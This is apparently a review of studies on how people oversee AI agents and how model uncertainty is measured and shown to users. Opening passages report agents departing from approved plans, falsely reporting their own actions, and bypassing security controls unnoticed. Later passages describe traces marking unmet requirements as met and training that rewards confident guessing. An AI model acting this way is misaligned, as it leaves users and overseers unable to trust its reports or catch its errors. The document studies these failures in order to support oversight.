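Users' complaints give reason to doubt the first rule. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 kinds. In 11.5 per cent of cases, the agent departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan. In another 10.3 per cent, it falsely reported its own actions. One agent reported updating 15 files when it had left one of them unchanged. The most common complaint, at 15.4 per cent, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

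These percentages reflect what people post about, mostly in coding communities, not how often agents fail. When Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users, the share of users who had encountered each kind of failure was not clearly related to that kind's share of the Reddit reports.

The same users rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Flattery, for instance, is visible in the conversation, but an agent that bypasses a security control may leave no sign there. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. They were responding to short written scenarios, so the ratings show what people expect to notice, which may differ from what they would notice in practice.

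An ordinary action trace lists steps in order, so it can show that the agent edited a file without showing that the file was outside the task. The closing summary has a different weakness, because it comes from the agent the user is trying to check. Mittal and colleagues suggest a preview of the whole task before it starts, a display that groups actions under the user's goals and flags changes of plan, and screenshots or short replays as evidence afterwards. They did not test these ideas.

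### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested what happens when developers' code is wrong but passes its tests. In the experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

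Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they had rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so their answers to a display that asked "Are you sure?" would have revealed very little about whether they had resolved it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realize what it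 meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the code, so the difference does not show that they would have found more defects by checking more slowly.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Tasks also varied in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8 to 75 per cent, though the difference remained after adjustment for this. Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often after a visible failure (40 per cent) as before one (39 per cent). The result justifies a larger experiment, but the evidence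 is still too weak for designers to assume that vigilance lasts for exactly one task.

If the effect is real, better agents could make oversight harder, because users would see fewer failures and so be less alert to them. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should show what a passing check establishes and which requirements remain untested.

### Showing the process or the requirements

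A display can show the steps the agent took, or it can start from the result and list what the user required and what the agent assumed. The second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared these approaches. Twelve people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the main steps. A written answer linked its claims and the agent's actions to screenshots. A "specification" listed requirements, each ticked or left blank, and then the agent's assumptions.

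| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Written answer with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This mistake was easy to make with the flowchart, because a sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly. But each kind of summary was used with different tasks, and only three of them, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between the summaries. Participants also took the longest with the specification, and some felt lost without seeing the process and went back to the full trace.

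For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one.

Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old one, too small a difference to mean much in a study of this size. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface's slight advantage came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected when using the old one. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though the confidence interval for this effect includes zero.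 When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

The ticks may explain some of that misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it had not been. This was realistic, because a working product might well fill in the list from the same source. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

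Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tested a different kind of display for coding agents, a graph that shows what the parts of a program do and how they are connected, and updates as the agent changes the code. Eight developers used it and eight had only a chat window. Everyone completed the tasks, and the two groups scored similarly on the main test of how well they understood the program. The developers with the graph reported more mental demand and less trust in the agent. Lower trust could be an advantage if the agent deserves less, but the similar comprehension scores are no evidence that the graph helped developers judge how much to trust it.

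None of these studies shows that a new display helps people catch more errors in a fair comparison. The main reason to show requirements and assumptions first is that they address the difference between what the user wants and what the agent is doing. A trace might mention the aquarium's non-resident price somewhere among dozens of steps. The statement "Assumed: you do not live in Washington" shows the same choice where the user can correct it, and participants did use such statements to find errors. The ticks are harder to justify because they rely on the agent's own account. They would be more informative if they were based on other evidence, such as the contents of the shopping cart or the museum's confirmation page.

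For the museum tickets, the mother could first see that the visit is on Saturday but not in the morning, that the agent assumed a reseller was acceptable, and that it could not confirm whether the reseller's tickets are valid. The first two points let her reject the plan without reading how the agent arrived at it. To find out whether the tickets are valid, she needs the page the agent checked. She would also need the action trace to find out whether the agent had already given the reseller her children's names, since the tickets might not show it.

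## What uncertainty is and how it is measured

The museum-ticket agent could not confirm that the reseller's tickets were valid. Telling the mother that the agent is "not sure" would be true but not very useful, because what she should do depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the agent gives a number, such as 90 per cent, she needs some reason to believe it.

### Chance, missing knowledge and unclear requests

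Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to guess the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Using US life tables, the researchers calculated that even the best possible guesses would fall within the range only 56.8 per cent of the time on average.

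Other uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The date is not random, and his birth certificate would remove the uncertainty.

A system can also be uncertain about what the user meant. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells an AI model which pieces to place but can't see the pieces it has to choose from. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the model has to ask which one they meant, because it can't find out by studying the pieces more closely. But GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5 per cent of instructions, and GPT-5 after 16.7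 per cent.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The distinction depends on the model. Whether a 60-year-old man lives to 80 is a matter of chance for a model that receives only age and sex, but part of that uncertainty is missing knowledge for a model that could also use his medical records. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that practical methods for separating the two are often unreliable.

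### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent should be correct. A single answer can't show this, so researchers sort many answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

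Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a system answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, and all of it comes from the answers with 90 per cent confidence.

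A second system also gets 69 of the 100 answers right but gives a confidence of 69 per cent every time. Its ECE is zero, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The confidence has no discrimination, which is the ability of a signal to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 69 right and 31 wrong answers of the system in the table form 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of these pairs, and the two are tied in 1,059. The AUROC is therefore about 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 of the system that always gives a confidence of 69 per cent.

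Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If the developers of the system in the table changed every "90 per cent" to "75 per cent", its ECE would fall to zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.58. Relabelling the groups cannot separate the 45 right answers from the 15 wrong ones that had the same confidence.

ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, and in a wide bin the two can cancel out. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The system in the table scores 0.222, the system that always gives 69 per cent scores 0.214, and the relabelled system scores 0.209. The Brier score thus reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score could result from either or both.

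A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its success rate. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle, with a probability for each. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, excluded 13 that were already solved or unsuitable as stated. The model solved 9 of the other 87 (10.3 per cent), although its average forecast was 61.7 per cent. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

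But the AUROC was 0.714, although this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a chance of success of at least 75 per cent (23.5 per cent), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7.1 per cent). A mathematician could use such forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts will succeed. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the list left out every problem the model rated below 50 per cent, including any it would have solved.

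### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model already calculates a probability for every token it writes, so reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. However, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers of commercial models usually hide them. The probabilities also measure how likely a wording is, not whether it is true. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them.

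Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. According to OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but less so after the later reinforcement learning. In the puzzle study, the token probabilities for the model's chosen action averaged 97 per cent, but only 53 per cent of the placements were right.

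Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Tao and colleagues credit to Farquhar and others, first groups the answers by meaning so that differences in wording don't count. It then calculates:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one and then comparing them.

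This method would have caught the invented birthdays, since each attempt gave a different date. It works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems, because all the answers come from the same weights.

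It is simpler to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the percentage is generated text. A model may have learned how people express confidence without learning how often it is right. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "true", so it again requires access to token probabilities.

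Tao and colleagues compared these methods on several models. The table shows their results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on two sets of factual questions. For the last row, a separate small model converted phrases such as "probably" into numbers.

| Method | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
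| P(True) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Stated percentage | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Hedging words | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Agreement was the best calibrated method on both sets, but token probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones on PopQA. On SimpleQA, P(True) did this no better than chance. No method was well calibrated on the harder questions of SimpleQA, where the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34.

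### Sets of answers with a guarantee

A system can give a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, instead of attaching a number to one answer. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose a developer has 99 questions with known answers and wants 90 per cent coverage. For each question, the model produces a score for how badly the right answer fits, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

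If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, the set will contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will need large sets. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so a system could meet it by covering 95 per cent of easy cases and 70 per cent of hard ones. The method also needs a list of candidate answers, which is easy to provide for diagnoses or train times but not for a contract summary.

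The greatest practical weakness is the need for labelled examples that resemble the cases the system will handle. Ordinary corrections of confidence have the same weakness. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used one set of trivia questions to correct the P(True) values of small open models, then applied the correction to a different set. The models gave an answer only if its corrected probability exceeded 75 per cent, but they made so many mistakes that they would have scored higher by never answering.

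### How well calibrated current models are

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, and they were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. When a guess about a person's lifespan had to be within one year of the truth, average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions overall, with an expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

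This pattern can arise when confidence responds only partly to difficulty, even without any special tendency to boast. Accuracy then falls faster than confidence as questions get harder, and rises faster as they get easier. Calibration measured on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to calibration on another.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 per cent.

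Scoring worse than 0.1875 doesn't necessarily mean that those five models are badly calibrated. The system that always gives 69 per cent is perfectly calibrated and right far more often than a random guesser, yet its Brier score of 0.214 is also worse than 0.1875. But a perfectly calibrated system can't score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, is poorly calibrated.

Newer models can also be underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text, and the Claude models understated their confidence. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80 per cent or more in only 0.3 per cent of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1 per cent and was overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 43 per cent and an accuracy of 5 per cent.

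### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models produce confident falsehoods partly because of how developers train and test them. During pretraining, a model can learn spelling from regularities in its data, but it can't infer facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. In their simplified mathematical setting, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

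Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between models and methods, so they may favour a model that guesses over one that abstains.

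The remedy they propose is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if q is greater than t. With a target of 75 per cent, the penalty for a mistake is 3 points, so a model with 60 per cent confidence has an expected score of −0.6 points if it answers and should abstain.

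The argument shows that the scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, which is another incentive to guess and would remain if the benchmarks changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* responds to such claims by arguing that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The two positions seem compatible, since Xu and others count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know".

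Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a commercial objection, arguing that the user experience would suffer if ChatGPT answered even 30 per cent of queries with "I don't know". It calls that figure a conservative estimate based on the paper. But the paper's 20 per cent was a hypothetical figure about birthdays, not a share of users' queries. With an explicit target, users who want a best guess can also set t to zero. The objection is stronger against a high default target that users can't change.

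It is less clear whether models can follow a stated target. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with different targets in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. All four models abstained more often as the target rose. But when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, each would have scored higher by never answering.

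Smaller models may not respond to the target. In Moon's tests of 12 versions of open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the target from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A model that often abstains may therefore be reacting to the wording of the request rather than the stakes.

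Earlier attempts to train models to follow a confidence target also failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason. The usual training method compares several responses to one question and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. This division removes the information about how heavily mistakes are penalized. If half the responses are wrong and half abstain, the wrong ones get −1 and the abstentions +1, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9.

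They dropped the division and scaled the rewards to stop large penalties from dominating training. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. So a single model can learn to adjust to the target, though its accuracy was still about nine points short when the target was 90 per cent.

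### How errors build up over an agent's steps

An agent that is very reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a whole task. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. For 20 steps at 98 per cent each:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a task has 20 independent steps and an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it would fail about one task in three. To succeed in 95 per cent of tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time. Small calibration errors also build up over the steps. If the agent reports 98 per cent confidence at each step but is right only 95 per cent of the time, it will complete about 36 per cent of tasks instead of the 67 per cent implied by its reported confidence.

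In practice errors are often correlated, because one misunderstanding can affect many steps. Suppose the agent misreads the request in one task out of ten and then gets each step right only 80 per cent of the time, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average accuracy per step is still 98 per cent, yet it completes about 90 per cent of 20-step tasks. For tasks of that length, a 2 per cent failure rate at each step is compatible with any task success rate from 60 per cent, if no two errors ever occur in the same task, to 98 per cent, if errors always occur together.

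An agent does much better if it can notice and repair its errors. If it fixes half of them before they affect anything else, each step in effect succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the whole task succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, the whole task succeeds 96 per cent of the time. These figures assume that its repairs don't break correct steps and that the errors can be undone. A non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can't be undone, so the probability just before payment matters most to the mother.

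A designer can also ask the agent for one probability for the whole task instead of multiplying the probabilities for each step. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks models for their chance of success before each command-line task, averages five replies, and compares the result with the model's success rate in repeated runs. Such an estimate can in principle allow for correlated errors and repairs. But the forecasts for the 87 conjectures, which were also whole-task estimates, were about six times too high. A forecast made before the agent starts also can't allow for a page that fails to load at step nine, unless the agent updates it along the way.

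## How users respond to stated uncertainty

Suppose the museum-ticket agent tells the mother that it estimates a 70 per cent chance that the reseller's tickets are valid. This will help her decide only if three conditions hold. The agent's estimates have to tend to be lower for invalid tickets than for valid ones. She has to interpret the estimate correctly. She also needs something useful to do when it is low, such as looking up the reseller on the museum's website. Experiments have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

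### Forms of stated uncertainty

The agent could express its doubts in several ways, and each leaves the mother with different work.

| Form | What the agent might show | What the mother has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "I am 70% confident in this plan" | Work out what the figure refers to and whether it is high enough |
| Verbal hedge | "The tickets are probably valid" | Turn "probably" into a rough chance |
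| Highlighted passage | The words "valid for all exhibitions" shaded red | Work out what might be wrong with them, without neglecting the rest |
| Range | "You will queue for 10 to 50 minutes" | Decide whether she could accept either end |
| Alternative answers | "Reseller A at 12:30 or reseller B at 11:00" | Compare them and choose |
| Clarifying question | "Would an afternoon visit suit you?" | Say what she wants |

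Ranges and alternative answers describe what might turn out to be true, so a user may not need a probability. If an agent estimates a queue at "10 to 50 minutes" and she would happily wait 50, the range is enough for her to decide. But she can't tell from the range alone whether the actual wait falls within it half the time or nearly always. Similarly, she can't tell how often a list of alternatives omits the right answer unless the agent also gives that rate.

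A clarifying question helps only with uncertainty about what the user wants. For example, a user knows whether an afternoon visit would suit her, but she knows no more than the agent about whether the tickets are valid.

### Why "probably" means different numbers

In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had a chance of about 65% in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

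Words like "probably" don't stand for agreed probabilities, so people infer a number from context. Someone who hears that snow is "likely" may well assume a lower probability in October than in January. People also hedge to be polite, so a listener has to guess whether "I think" expresses doubt.

Small changes in how an AI words its uncertainty can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this for answers that began with different phrases. People relied on the answer 52 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92 per cent with "I'm quite sure it's". The rate was only 4 per cent for "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", although someone who is 95 per cent sure could truthfully say they are not 100 per cent sure. The published rates are all multiples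 of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Chance could therefore explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between 4 and 92 per cent.

Whether a system expresses uncertainty in the first person may also matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When the system hedged in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Their accuracy seemed to improve because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

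### The same hedge in another language

Japanese speakers use expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" more routinely than English speakers do, so Japanese readers may treat them as less of a warning. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

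People relied more on replies in Japanese than in English at every strength of wording, including hedges. They relied on 79 per cent of strongly worded replies in Japanese, compared with an average of 66 per cent across all three groups in English.

Rathi and colleagues also asked language models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence in words. GPT-4o hedged in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers, while 80 per cent of its Mandarin answers were strongly worded. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 15 per cent in Japanese. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates, the researchers estimated that a strongly worded answer would be wrong and a reader would rely on it 7.5 per cent of the time in English and 11.7 per cent in Japanese.

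This calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which was reasonable in an experiment where they never saw the full answer. It also leaves out how often the model uses strong wording, so it doesn't show that Japanese users believe more wrong answers overall. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may word their answers differently. The more lasting result is that a translated hedge may not have the same effect as the original.

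Leaving out hedges also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely even more on plain answers than on strongly worded ones, and that models seldom express confidence unless asked.

### What a percentage refers to

People may not know what a confidence percentage measures, even though it is more exact than a word. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

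The researchers then had 5,151 US adults each rate one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Some screenshots had no indicator and some only source icons. The rest expressed high or low confidence through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or wording next to the sources.

People rated high-confidence answers only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). The type of confidence indicator made no significant difference to this gap. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed exact, yet in the experiment percentages received the lowest initial trust ratings of all the indicators. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, but a wrong answer reduced trust more if the chatbot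 had expressed high confidence.

Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so their experiment can't show whether accurate indicators would help. It also measured people's impressions of a screenshot rather than their decisions. It does suggest that people adjust their judgement very little in response to a confidence label when they have to guess what it means.

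People also infer confidence from the wording and length of an ordinary answer. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that discusses its doubts at length could therefore weaken the warning by making the answer longer.

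### Hedges on the wrong answers

People who understand a hedge will still make bad decisions if the model often hedges right answers and fails to hedge wrong ones. To test this, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle in which a person tells an AI model which pieces to place. They asked participants what they would do next, such as accept the move, undo it or ask the model to check.

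| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model's own estimate was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the model's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

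Hedges worked very well when the researchers placed them only on wrong moves, but no real product could do this because it would have to know which moves were wrong. When the model's uncertainty determined where the hedges went, they did more harm than good. People accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but over 18 points fewer right ones. The three kinds of message that included a description differed by less than two words in average length, so length is unlikely to explain the results.

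The problem was the model's stated confidence in its choices, which distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance on the moves in this study. People responded sensibly to the hedges and had no way of knowing that the hedges were unreliable.

Poorly placed hedges do more harm as a model improves, because there are more right answers for people to doubt. Only about 36 per cent of the moves in the study were right. At that rate, the figures in the table imply that people would respond appropriately about 56 per cent of the time with the description alone and 54 per cent with the model's own hedges. If 90 per cent of the moves were right and people accepted moves at the same rates as in the study, the figures would be 75 and 59 per cent.

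The exact description helped even though it stated no uncertainty, because people could compare it with their own instruction. A ticket plan that included the day and the seller would let the mother make the same kind of comparison.

### Uncertainty about answers, steps and words

Some parts of a long answer may be certain and others guesses, so showing uncertainty in more detail might help people find the weak points. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, whose answers were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities. Everyone could open the model's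 links or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from about 83 to 89 per cent when its answer was right and from 52 to 57 per cent when it was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detail reassured people. When only a few words in a paragraph are red, the rest may look safe.

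People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched the web for 25 per cent of questions, compared with 34 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they opened fewer links. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for outside evidence, but the scores came from the model whose answer they were supposed to check.

These results do not isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design. The study also used the model's uncalibrated estimates, as a real product might, and better estimates could have had different effects.

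Highlighting can help users when what it marks suits the task. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and others had 30 programmers work with AI-written code. The programmers finished faster when the highlights marked the parts they would probably need to edit, but highlighting the tokens that the model had considered least likely did not help.

### When people struggle with the same cases

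In an early experiment reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from details such as age, occupation and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They understood these figures, which matched the model's actual accuracy well. Participants earned a small bonus for correct predictions.

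As the researchers had hoped, people trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, but the final predictions they made were no more accurate. According to Poelitz and colleagues, this was because people also struggled with the cases in which the model had low confidence.

When users decide a model's low-confidence cases themselves, the confidence score improves accuracy only if they do better than the model on those cases. Suppose a model is right in 54 of 60 high-confidence cases and 24 of 40 low-confidence ones, for a total of 78 out of 100. A user follows the model in the first group and decides the second group herself. If she also gets 24 of those 40 right, the total is still 78. If she gets 30 right because she has information the model lacks, the total rises to 84, even though the confidence score is equally good in both scenarios.

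Zhang and colleagues' experiment had eight conditions with nine people in each, so it could have missed a modest gain. Their explanation is still convincing, because it follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't assume that people misread anything. They also tried explaining individual predictions, but found no noticeable improvement in people's judgement of when to trust the model.

The medical questions probably caused a similar problem in Villavicencio and colleagues' study. One participant reported verifying answers carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. A search engine is of limited use to someone who can't judge what the results mean. But the difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because first-person hedges improved accuracy on medical questions in the 2024 experiment.

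### Choosing what to check in a long answer

People rarely have time to verify every fact in a long answer, even when they are able to. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lists the passages most worth checking, in order of priority. For each passage, it describes what might be wrong, such as a possible confusion between two locations, and suggests how to check.

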